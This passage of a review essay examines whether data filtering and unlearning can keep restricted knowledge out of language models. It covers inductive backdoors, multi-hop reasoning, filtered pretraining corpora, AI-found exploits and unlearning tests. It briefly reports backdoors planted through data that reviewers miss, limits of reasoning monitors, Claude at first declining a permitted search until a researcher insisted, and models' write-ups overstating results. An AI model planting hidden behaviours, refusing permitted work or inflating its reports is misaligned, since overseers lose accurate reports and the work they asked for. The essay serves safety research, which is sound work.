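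In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues found that a model can adopt a character that no training example describes. They fine-tuned a model to give 19th-century names for birds, and it began to behave in general as if it were living then. They also fine-tuned a model on biographical facts that were each harmless but together suggested a particular historical person, and the model took on that person's character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes such facts as evoking a persona without explicitly naming it.

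The paper also introduced the inductive backdoor. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. An attacker normally plants one by training the model on examples that pair the trigger with the behaviour, which a reviewer could in principle find. With an inductive backdoor, the training data contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour, and the model learns both by generalising from a pattern in the data. As with the maintenance schedule and the safety report, a reviewer who checks the examples one at a time finds nothing to object to.

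Fine-tuning can also change a model in odd ways that don't involve this kind of inference. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) cites the bird-name result and looks for something similar in politics. Terry fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, on just under 100 examples each. One copy learned to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites, and the other to name teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the southern copy would become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal.

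Both copies changed their answers to nine political questions, sometimes by a lot. The original model rated its support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 5 out of 9, while both copies often gave 0. But the two copies changed in much the same way, with no clear lean to either side. If each had worked out a regional identity from its teams, their answers should have diverged. Terry suggests that fine-tuning may have taught the copies to state opinions, which the original usually declined to do, or made them less coherent. One copy explained its score on abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The study is therefore poor evidence that the models joined any clues, though it is good evidence that narrow fine-tuning has side effects.

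### Two facts that don't connect

In the city experiment, thousands of documents gave clues to the same hidden value. Restricted knowledge may instead require connecting facts from separate documents, with one linking A to B and another linking B to C. Language models are surprisingly bad at making these connections unless they can write out the steps.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, invented facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in the city of Showing". They then asked the models which city Russ's spouse was born in. The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and usually answered the combined question correctly if they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. They did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, even though the training data included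 the combined answers for 450 other sets of facts.

The models did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, and when only one of the facts was new. After Llama 3 8B learned that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language, because it had already learned who created Scala. It answered about 20 per cent of such questions correctly. This is consistent with the city experiment, where the food question also combines a new link with old knowledge.

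Part of the reason training finds hidden cities but not chains may be that only learning the cities reduces the loss. Encoding that City 50337 is Paris makes thousands of distance statements easier to predict. But if the documents mention Russ's marriage to Hay and Hay's birth in Showing only separately, encoding the birthplace of Russ's spouse makes none of them easier to predict. As Balesni and colleagues note, the name Russ then helps to predict Hay but not Showing.

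The model must then connect the facts while it answers, and its structure makes this difficult. The input passes through the layers once, in order, so an early layer has to find the middle term of the chain (Hay) before a later layer can look up the next fact. Balesni and colleagues tried to make this easier by training the lower layers on the first facts and the upper layers on the second, but the models still failed.

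Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, also found that models have more trouble combining facts when one of them was taught by fine-tuning. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches a model that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and a user asks for the head of state of that person's country. The model has learned to output "Japan" as the country, but in the middle layers, where the lookup of the head of state begins, its activations still resemble those for the old country. Three models of 7 to 8 billion weights correctly answered 51 to 55 per cent of two-step questions about facts from pretraining, but only about 30 per cent when fine-tuning had changed the first fact. Replacing the activations with those for the new country largely repaired the second step. Shi then built a method that trains the model to produce the right activations from the start. With it, Qwen2.5-7B reached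 71 per cent, above its 54 per cent on facts from pretraining. The weakness therefore comes partly from current fine-tuning methods, and a better method can remove much of it.

### How much data a chain needs

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch to see what would make them chain facts without writing out the steps. They invented 100,000 people, each with attributes such as a birthday, a university, a friend and an enemy. The pretraining text included a biography of every person. For some people, it also included passages that combined two facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The best model correctly answered 78 per cent of the two-step questions about these people that it had not trained on. For people who had only biographies, accuracy never rose above about 2 per cent, even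 when the model recalled 97 per cent of the single facts.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with meaningless symbols in place of people. A model could chain two facts only if the second had already been the second step in some training question. When the researchers changed the network to pass each input through the same layers twice, it could chain the other facts as well.

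Longer chains need far more examples. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, used 500 invented people and 20 kinds of relationship. A small model learned two-step questions from 20,000 examples, but it needed ten times as many for three steps and a hundred times as many for four. The cause is the number of possible chains that start from each person:

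$$20^2 = 400 \qquad 20^3 = 8{,}000 \qquad 20^4 = 160{,}000$$

When the researchers allowed only one kind of relationship in each of the first two steps of a four-step question, there were again 400 possible chains, and 20,000 examples were again enough. Teaching the shorter chains first reduced the number of examples needed for the longer ones, but that number still rose steeply with chain length.

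These models were tiny and their data artificial. Karmim and colleagues say it is an open question whether related facts that naturally appear near each other in long documents could replace deliberate examples. A November 2026 result suggests that ordinary text helps little at moderate scale. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion weights after general pretraining on up to a trillion tokens. The questions required a model to follow one link and then retrieve a birth year, and guessing would score 33 per cent. Most models scored within 5 percentage points of that. The largest standard models reached about 50 per cent, but lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of background text came with the question.

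### What written reasoning changes

Most of these failures occur when a model must answer without reasoning first. A model that reasons at length before answering can write "Russ is married to Hay", which makes the name Hay part of its input. On the next pass, it can look up Hay's birthplace from the first layer onwards, as if someone had asked about Hay directly. Each step then requires recalling only one fact, which these models do well. A chain of five facts takes five recalls, and the training set doesn't need to grow exponentially with the length of the chain.

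The failures therefore offer developers little reassurance. If a filter removes every document that states a dangerous conclusion but leaves its two premises in separate documents, a model that must answer immediately may not reach the conclusion. But a model that can recall both premises and write them down probably will.

Written reasoning at least gives the developer something to monitor. Balesni and colleagues were interested in two-step questions because, if models could not combine even two facts without writing out the steps, any elaborate harmful plan would have to appear in their writing. They concluded that the evidence does not support a claim that strong, because the same models fail or succeed depending on how they learned the facts. Monitoring also can't catch an inference that happened during training. A model that has come to associate City 50337 with Paris can answer "Paris"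 with no reasoning to inspect.

Written reasoning can use only what the model can recall. A model that has seen each of 5,045 noisy distances once probably can't recall enough of them to do the geometry in writing, so it can combine such clues only during training. The two-step tests are also easier than real research, because the question specifies which facts to chain. Don Swanson had no such question when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, and most of his work was finding the link between them.

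### From prepared datasets to a filtered corpus

Clues in a filtered pretraining corpus would be much sparser than in the city experiment, where every document was a clue and carried the right code name. If 5,045 clues were spread through the 410 million web documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered, about one document in 81,000 would be a clue. The clues would also differ in wording, some would be wrong, and few would share a label. The poor results on the unlabelled functions suggest that the missing label alone would make the clues considerably harder to join.

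*The Missing Half* (2026) offers some evidence on whether models can use information diluted in ordinary text. Researchers trained models on ordinary text mixed with documents containing background information, then checked whether the models exploited that information for harmful ends in a later stage of training. Some models did when the share of such documents was large enough, but the researchers saw no effect at 10 per cent. Real clues to a restricted fact would be far scarcer than that. But exploiting information is a more demanding test than having it, and even a tiny share of a very large corpus can amount to thousands of documents. The experiment does not show whether the share or the number matters more.

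Research on grammar offers the closest comparison with a filtered corpus. One study removed every sentence showing a particular grammatical construction and found that models generally still learned it, with a modest loss of accuracy. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, followed up by looking for the remaining sentences that were responsible. They trained models with 67 million weights on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 points of grammar, they estimated which 60,000 sentences had helped most without being direct examples, then deleted those sentences and retrained the model. Accuracy fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary.

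Five of the constructions were common enough for the researchers to delete 60,000 direct examples instead. This did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence, and so did deleting the sentences that shared the most words with the test questions. A keyword filter chooses documents by roughly this kind of word overlap, so it would have left much of the useful evidence in place.

Grammar is a favourable case, though, because almost every sentence carries some information about it, while very few documents help identify which laboratory handles pathogens. The study shows that pretraining can make up for missing direct evidence when indirect evidence is plentiful, but there may be very little indirect evidence of a restricted fact.

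Other differences between pretraining and fine-tuning might instead make clues easier to join in pretraining. Treutlein and colleagues note that the variety of pretraining data, which might bury the clues, might also help a model draw inferences from them. Shi's results show that models use facts from pretraining better than facts from ordinary fine-tuning. Scale may help too, since GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5. None of the newer experiments on hidden values used a model with more than 27 billion weights, so they may understate what larger models can do.

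On this evidence, a model is most likely to infer a restricted fact when the fact is a new link between things the model already knows and many documents bear on that link. Examples include which laboratory handles pathogens and the identity of an anonymous author with a large body of work. A detailed laboratory procedure seems much harder to infer this way if filtering has also removed the concepts it depends on. None of the experiments had a model assemble anything so complicated from indirect clues alone.

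A more direct test would be to plant indirect clues to an invented secret in a pretraining corpus and vary the clues' number, accuracy and wording. Researchers have already used this approach to measure how many times a fact must be stated outright before a model learns it. Developers could use the equivalent number for implied facts to determine how much a filter can safely leave in the data.

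## When general ability makes up for missing knowledge

A model can combine clues to work out a restricted fact that no document states. It can also work out some facts without clues, by reasoning from material that no developer would think of removing. For example, Yudkowsky's mathematician must never know whether 333 is prime, but can work it out with ordinary arithmetic.

### Facts to work out and facts to look up

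A fact is derivable if the permitted data already settles it and only the reasoning is missing. Theorems are derivable from axioms, and a flaw in a published program is derivable from the program's code. A fact is observable if someone has to look at the world to learn it, for instance by taking a measurement or by reading the slip of paper with the password on it. If $Y$ is the restricted fact and $X$ is all of the permitted data, the two extremes are:

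$$H(Y \mid X) = 0 \quad \text{(a theorem)} \qquad\qquad H(Y \mid X) = H(Y) \quad \text{(a random password)}$$

Most measurements fall somewhere between them, because the permitted data narrows down the answer without settling it.

Deleting every page that describes a software flaw from a model's training data doesn't remove the flaw from the software, so a model that can read the code can still find it. The deletion only delays this, and the length of the delay depends on how well the model reasons and how much computation someone will pay for. By contrast, deleting every copy of a random password can keep the model ignorant of it permanently.

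As methods improve, AI systems can work out more facts that once had to be observed. For decades, biologists learned a protein's shape by measuring it, which could take months of laboratory work. In 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicted many shapes from the proteins' sequences about as accurately as experiments measure them. AlphaFold still depended on observation, because it had learned from well over 100,000 measured shapes. But if a developer in 2015 had withheld one protein's shape from a system, believing that only a laboratory could supply it, a system might have been able to predict that shape five years later.

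### A weakness nobody had written down

In 2026 a model worked out a cryptographic attack that no training document could have contained. The target, HAWK, was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview, working with one of the company's researchers, found the attack, which in effect halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

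No filter could have removed this weakness from the training data, because nobody knew about it. It followed from HAWK's public specification. Claude's agents could read published cryptography papers and run calculations, and they began with a long literature review. Earlier papers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry would make an attack possible, but had left open whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK. Withholding those papers would probably have slowed the work, perhaps by a lot. The researcher was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on matters such as how to keep track of ideas.

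It helped that Claude could check its answer by running the attack, which is a program, on a small version of HAWK to see whether it recovered the key. Swanson's idea about fish oil couldn't be checked this way and had to wait for a clinical trial. Even in mathematics, checking an answer can take longer than finding it. Claude needed about a week to devise a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

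Claude had at first declined to look for that second attack, saying that nobody could improve on the existing ones, until a researcher insisted that it search for new ideas. So when a developer asks a model to derive something dangerous and gets nothing back, the result may reflect how hard the model tried rather than what it can do.

### Removing the hacking from a coding model

HAWK is a single success, and companies have more reason to publish successes than failures. Comparing a model with and without the removed material is a better way to measure how far general ability replaces it. Moonshot made such a comparison in October 2026, shortly before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

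Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion weights, with much more training added after pretraining. A large part of this was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as this later training grew. The company attributed the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data (from a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning) and to security exercises among the reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. Moonshot's stated aim, quoted in The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, was to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier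 of cyber capability".

Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. The table's scores for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival company's model, come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

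| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (the predecessor) | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (a rival open model) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |

The unfiltered version scored 57.2 percentage points higher than K3, and removing the security material reduced that improvement by 9.5 points, about a sixth. This fraction understates the effect a little, because differences shrink as scores approach 100 per cent. Filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. On a log-odds scale, which corrects for the shrinking differences, filtering cancelled about 27 per cent of the improvement, so most of the improvement remained on either measure.

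K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's model, which was already available, but would have scored above it if the security material had not been filtered out. This fits Moonshot's aim of not advancing the frontier, which is a much weaker aim than keeping the model ignorant.

If the security material had been the main source of the improvement, removing it should have reduced that improvement by far more than a sixth. The most likely explanation is that general coding practice teaches most of the same skill, since a security flaw is a mistake in a program. Suppose a program reserves memory for a 16-character name but never checks the name's length. To find out why it crashes, a programmer has to notice that a longer name spills into neighbouring memory, work out what it overwrites, and run the program to confirm the guess. An attacker has to understand all of this too, and then choose the spilled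 characters so that they do something useful. Only the last step is specific to attacks, and it relies on facts about memory and processors that any good operating systems course teaches.

Reinforcement learning on coding tasks also rewards a model for guessing what is wrong, running the code, reading the error and trying again. Much of exploit writing follows the same cycle. In Moonshot's test, the model did not need to remember the flaws, because it had the code and a hint in its context.

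However, the experiment is a weak test of filtering in general. Moonshot appears to have left K3's pretraining unchanged, so K3.1 Pro presumably retained whatever security knowledge K3 had. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, filtered from the first stage of training. Removing security text from pretraining as well might have lowered the model's score by more than 9.5 points.

The figures also come from Moonshot's own test, which may be fairly easy. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing bodies, gave K3 a score of 32 per cent on a public test built from 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. All of that was partial credit. K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, whereas the strongest models did so for about 20 of the flaws. On Moonshot's test, K3 ran code of its own choosing in a third of the tasks. An 81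 per cent score on that test therefore doesn't show how the released model would do against harder targets.

Stronger general-purpose models have since attacked a network that its builders had tried to secure. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a test in which the UK AI Security Institute simulated a fictional company's network and planted no vulnerabilities in it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the network's services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

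The test conditions helped the models because their safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than the institute had intended. The test did not compare models trained with and without security texts, so we can't tell how much of their skill came from such texts. But no text described a route through this particular network. The models had to discover one by probing, so they were observing as well as reasoning. Software is unusually open to this kind of attack because a model can easily run experiments on it.

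### Viruses and their relatives

Nobody can calculate a virus's genome from first principles, but a model that has learned the genomes of some viruses has partly learned those of their relatives. Related viruses have similar sequences because they descend from common ancestors and their proteins have to work under the same physical constraints.

Evo 2, an open-weight genome model, predicts the next letter of a DNA sequence much as a language model predicts the next token. Its developers kept viruses that infect humans out of its training data. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Siegel and Henderson, 2025) describes BioRiskEval, a set of tests for whether such a model can recover what its developers excluded. The tests cover predicting viral sequences, the effects of mutations, and a virus's capacity to cause disease. The researchers fine-tuned the version of Evo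 2 with 7 billion weights on a small collection of viruses related to an excluded type. The model generalised to the excluded type within 50 steps, which took less than an hour on a single high-end processor.

The researchers supplied new material, so the model did not derive this result from permitted data alone. The target's relatives were probably missing from Evo 2's training data too, since its developers had excluded all viruses that infect organisms with complex cells. The result shows that an attacker doesn't need data on the target if data on its relatives is available.

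Wei and colleagues also found that Evo 2 still had some of the excluded knowledge. They recovered it by probing, which means training a small predictor on the model's activations, as Song and Shmatikov did. Here too, part of the result may come from what the predictor learned in its own training. Still, it suggests that Evo 2 learned something about the excluded genomes from the permitted ones. In all these tests the model makes predictions about viruses, which is very different from designing or producing one.

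The filtered language models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood 10,000 steps, 200 times as many as the fifty here. Part of the gap probably comes from what was measured, because a model's loss can recover before the model learns particular facts, as with Glarou and Jaggi's medical models. The subjects also differ. A fact about a laboratory technique may appear in only a handful of papers and follow from nothing else in the corpus, whereas a virus may have hundreds of known relatives that a model could generalize from.

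### Precise knowledge and general tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues proposed that developers can filter out precise knowledge that comes from a small subset of documents, but not general tendencies, or propensities. Their own results support the claim about knowledge, since their models fell to chance on exact biological facts when they couldn't compare the answer options. Betley and colleagues' work gives some support to the claim about tendencies. Training on bird names made their model behave as if it lived in the 19th century, and a filter that looked for old-fashioned attitudes would have passed all of those names.

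Moonshot's result fits the proposal poorly. Writing an exploit takes great precision, because one wrong memory address makes it fail, yet removing the security material left most of the skill intact. Genomes are also extremely precise information, and Evo 2 became better at predicting excluded genomes after very little fine-tuning.

The proposal seems to depend mainly on the condition that the knowledge comes from a small subset of documents. Precise facts often, but not always, meet this condition. The main consideration is how much of the knowledge a model could rebuild by reasoning from the remaining data. A model can easily rebuild a tendency such as rudeness because examples of it are everywhere, and it can easily rebuild an exploit because the code determines how the exploit works.

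Researchers could test this version of the proposal. It predicts that, within a single subject, filtering should hide arbitrary details, such as a temperature somebody found by trial and error, better than it hides the principles that explain why a method works. A simple first test would be to sort the WMDP-Bio questions into these two groups and compare filtered and unfiltered models on each. If the prediction is right, it is moderately encouraging for developers who want to restrict laboratory science, where many steps depend on details that nobody can calculate, but discouraging for anyone who wants to restrict hacking.

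### Asking models to make a discovery again

Researchers can measure derivation by hiding a known discovery from a model and checking whether the model makes it again. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a similar test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It took a recent AI training method invented by human researchers and asked two models that had never seen it to come up with one that worked as well. The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups made the results sound better than they were.

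Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but still didn't fully solve the task. These models already knew of the method, so their results don't measure rediscovery. Every such test has this problem, because later models learn about a discovery once people publish it, and the researchers then have to find a new one to hide.

These scores are far less impressive than the attack on HAWK. One reason may be that Epoch AI chose its target beforehand and reported what happened, whereas Anthropic's post focuses on its two best results. The problems also differ. A mathematical attack can be worked out largely on paper and tested in hours. Whether a training method works is closer to a fact that has to be observed, because no theory predicts it reliably. Somebody has to train a model to find out, and every wrong guess costs money.

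Rediscovery tests may also underestimate some risks, because they check whether a model can find one particular result, while an attacker can often use any of several. For example, a developer who wants to hide which laboratory handles pathogens only has to keep the model from working out that one fact, but a developer who wants to prevent hacking has to keep it from finding any working exploit.

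Models that learn only from old texts allow a cleaner experiment, because nobody writing those texts could have known what came later. *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (Tshitoyan et al., 2019) describes such an experiment with a very simple language model, which represented each word in the abstracts of scientific papers as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words that appear in similar contexts. The researchers trained versions of the model on papers published before various years, then looked for materials whose numbers were close to those for "thermoelectric" (able to turn heat into electricity) but which nobody had yet studied for that purpose. Over the following five years, the model's top 50 suggestions were about eight times as likely as a random material to be studied as thermoelectrics.

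So the older papers contained hints of later work that even a crude model could use. But the test counts materials that scientists went on to study, whether or not they turned out to be good, and the model's suggestions were only candidates for laboratory testing.

In 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released talkie, a far more capable model with 13 billion weights, trained on English text from before 1931. They showed it a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. It sometimes succeeded, mostly with one-line programs or small changes to an example, but it did much worse than a comparable model trained on modern text. As happens with every filter, some later writing slipped into the corpus, and the model learned a little about the Second World War from it.

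### How much a perfect reasoner could infer

Later systems could derive more than today's models can, and Yudkowsky argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that the upper limit is extremely high. Most of the piece is a story about a very intelligent human race that notices stars changing brightness in a pattern. The pattern is a series of pictures from beings in another universe, who are running ours as a simulation. The beings think so slowly that people have ten years to study each picture, and from a few pictures people work out a great deal about the physics of the beings' universe. The people stand for an AI, and the slow beings for its human developers.

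Yudkowsky wrote that a perfect reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory of gravity.

The argument rests on counting bits. Each bit of evidence can at best halve the number of equally likely theories, so a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write down needs only about 1,000 bits of evidence to pick it out. Three frames from a modest webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits for each pixel, contain far more:

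$$3 \times 640 \times 480 \times 24 \approx 22 \text{ million bits}$$

By this standard, people waste almost everything they see, and a mind that wasted less could get by with much less data.

The pseudonymous writer and physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that it could not. The main objection is that many different sets of physical laws would produce the same three frames. Nearly all of the 22 million bits describe the apple's colour, the light and the background. Three positions of the apple give a single estimate of its acceleration, in pixels, and the superintelligence doesn't know how big the apple is or how much time passes between frames.

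Bayes' rule shows what this does to the choice between relativity ($R$) and Newton's theory ($N$), given the frames ($D$):

$$\frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(D \mid N)} \times \frac{P(R)}{P(N)}$$

At the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's predictions for a falling apple by roughly one part in a billion. Over a one-metre fall, that is about a nanometre, while a pixel in a webcam picture might cover a millimetre. The frames are therefore almost exactly as probable under one theory as under the other, so the reasoner keeps its initial preference, which would normally be for the simpler theory.

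Yudkowsky claimed only that relativity would be under consideration. That claim is defensible, because a reasoner that lists every reasonably short theory will include relativity. But the list would be immense, and nothing in the frames would single relativity out. For a developer, a model that holds the restricted fact only as one of a billion equally good guesses is effectively ignorant of it, unless someone can easily test the guesses.

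Computation also limits what a reasoner can work out. A reasoner that weighed every possible theory could not run on any real computer, because the calculation would never finish. As titotal pointed out in *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023), physicists often can't solve equations they know to be right. The computation needed for an exact quantum-mechanical calculation grows exponentially with the number of electrons in a molecule. Chemists use approximations instead, and often need an experiment to find out how far to trust them. Many properties of materials are therefore derivable in principle, with a conditional entropy of zero, but are quickest to learn by measuring them in a laboratory.

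Titotal's objections are convincing about the apple but less reassuring about computation, because a clever enough system may find a shortcut that avoids the exact calculation. AlphaFold found one for proteins, and Claude's attack on HAWK removed a lot of work that experts had thought necessary.

A filtered language model is also much better placed to infer missing facts than a reasoner with three frames of video. It was trained on hundreds of billions of words, including the theory of relativity and the results of several centuries of experiments, but it lacks data on one particular subject. If the rest of its training data doesn't determine the restricted fact, the model can't work it out by reasoning better, and somebody has to give it the answer or the means to find out.

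## Removing or isolating knowledge inside the model

A developer who discovers after pretraining that a model has learned restricted knowledge can try to remove it through unlearning, which costs less than filtering the data and retraining. But it is often hard to tell whether unlearning has removed the knowledge or only hidden it. Newer methods act during pretraining instead. Some confine restricted knowledge to weights that the developer can later delete, and one trains the model to perform badly on the restricted subject.

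### Scrambling a subject's activations

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) is the unlearning method that researchers most often use as a comparison. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which also introduced the test questions that O'Brien and colleagues used. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still used RMU as the only comparison for its larger models.

RMU needs two collections of text, one about the restricted subject and one of ordinary material. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and fine-tunes another copy to minimise

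$$L = \lVert h'(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h'(x_r) - h(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the frozen model's activations at one chosen layer, and $h'$ is the activations at that layer in the model being changed. The restricted text is $x_f$, and the ordinary text is $x_r$. The vector $u$ points in a random direction, $c$ sets how far to push the activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term.

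The first term pushes the activations for restricted text towards the same meaningless point, whatever the text is about, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves enough memory to make the method practical for a model with 34 billion weights.

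The researchers also collected harmless biology papers to use as the ordinary text. They found that general Wikipedia articles worked better, because text close to the restricted subject tended to teach the model that subject again. But with Wikipedia articles, nothing in the loss specifically protects the model's knowledge of permitted biology.

An early version of the method pushed activations towards those of a "novice" in the subject instead of a random point. It cut the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5 to 57.0 per cent. For Yi-34B, a larger model, the WMDP-Bio score fell from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent and the MMLU score from 72.9 to 69.0 per cent.

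The researchers then trained linear predictors to read the right answers from the model's activations. These did only slightly better than guessing, which they took as a sign that the method had done more than mask the knowledge. But the method is designed to scramble the activations these predictors read, and most of the weights that store and use the knowledge had not changed.

### Testing whether forgotten facts come back

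One test of whether knowledge has been removed is to fine-tune the model on the restricted subject and see how quickly it recovers. But fine-tuning might teach the facts again rather than uncover them. To avoid this problem, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tried to remove a set of facts unrelated to each other, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. Knowing when one treaty was signed doesn't reveal when another was, so if the model recovers the facts it wasn't retrained on, they must still have been in its weights.

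Their standard for real removal uses mutual information. If $\theta$ is the original weights, $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning and $Y$ the answer to a question, then removal requires

$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different.

Deeb and Roger mostly used Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tried RMU and two other methods, one that raises the loss on the facts to be removed and one that trains the model on wrong answers. They set each method's strength so that accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5 per cent. Then they retrained the model on 628 of the removed facts and tested it on another 157. For facts learned in pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the model recovered at least 88 per cent of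 the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining.

Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU unlearning until accuracy on the material it was supposed to preserve fell to 25 per cent, but retraining still restored most of the forgotten years. The method had damaged permitted knowledge far more than the knowledge it targeted.

The results were different for invented birthdays, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. Retraining recovered most of them after RMU but less than 35 per cent after the other two methods. Many tests of unlearning use invented facts like these, so they may overstate how well the methods remove facts learned in pretraining.

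If a fact returns after the model is retrained on other facts, it must have been hidden. But a fact that stays missing might also be hidden, in a way that this retraining doesn't undo. The test also needs facts that don't help predict one another, so it works for dates but not for a skill such as programming.

Hidden knowledge can also return without an attacker. Developers usually compress a model before deployment by rounding each weight to one of a few levels, often 16. *Forgetting That Sticks* (Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) found that the unlearning methods it tested typically changed each weight by 47 to 828 times less than the gap between levels, so most weights round to the same value as before unlearning. Where unlearning had substantially reduced a model's score on hazardous questions, compression brought back a few percentage points. Other methods survived compression, but mostly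 because they had barely changed the model's answers. The experiments did not include RMU.

### What deserves the name "unlearning"

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that most of this work should not be called unlearning. They would reserve the word for methods whose result at least approximately matches a model that never trained on an exactly specified set of examples. They classify RMU as obfuscation. A model that had never seen the restricted papers would still make informed guesses about the subject, and nothing would have scrambled its activations.

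Their strict definition requires removing any ability the model gained from the data, as well as the data itself. Suppose a company trains a model on a competitor's worked solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and then has to remove them. The model might refuse to repeat any of the solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them. The company would have to remove that improvement too, unless a model trained without the solutions would have had it anyway.

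In another respect, the definition is too weak for a developer who wants a model to be ignorant, because permitted text may repeat the deleted information. Yoon and colleagues accept this, and say that a developer who wants the model to stay silent anyway is pursuing a different goal. Their terminology suits legal requests to delete data. Deeb and Roger's distinction between removing information and making it harder to reach is more useful for restricting knowledge.

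### A deleted fact in a family tree

Even if unlearning could remove any chosen fact completely, a model might still work the fact out from others that it had kept. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an invented family. A developer wants a model to forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, and it takes only a simple rule about families to restore the deleted fact:

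$$(\text{Camila},\text{husband},\text{Xavier}) \wedge (\text{Wyatt},\text{father},\text{Xavier}) \rightarrow (\text{Camila},\text{child},\text{Wyatt})$$

(The rule ignores stepchildren.) Deleting either of the two supporting facts blocks this deduction, but the model may be able to reach the same conclusion from other facts. It could do so, for example, if it had learned that Wyatt has a sister and that Camila is her mother. Wu and colleagues call a fact deeply unlearned only if none of their rules can derive it from the facts that remain. This can require deleting more than ten facts to hide one.

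They tested how well existing methods do this, using 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, along with 48 rules. They fine-tuned four models, the largest with 8 billion weights, on all the facts. Then they used four unlearning methods, not including RMU, to remove 55 of the family relationships, one at a time.

The researchers scored the methods on recall and accuracy. They identified sets of facts that would each be just enough, if deleted, to block every deduction. Recall is the share the method deleted from the set it came closest to deleting completely, and accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still knew. No method reached 0.8 on both measures with any model. The best recall was 0.75 when accuracy had to be at least 0.8, and the best accuracy was 0.77 when recall had to be at least 0.8.

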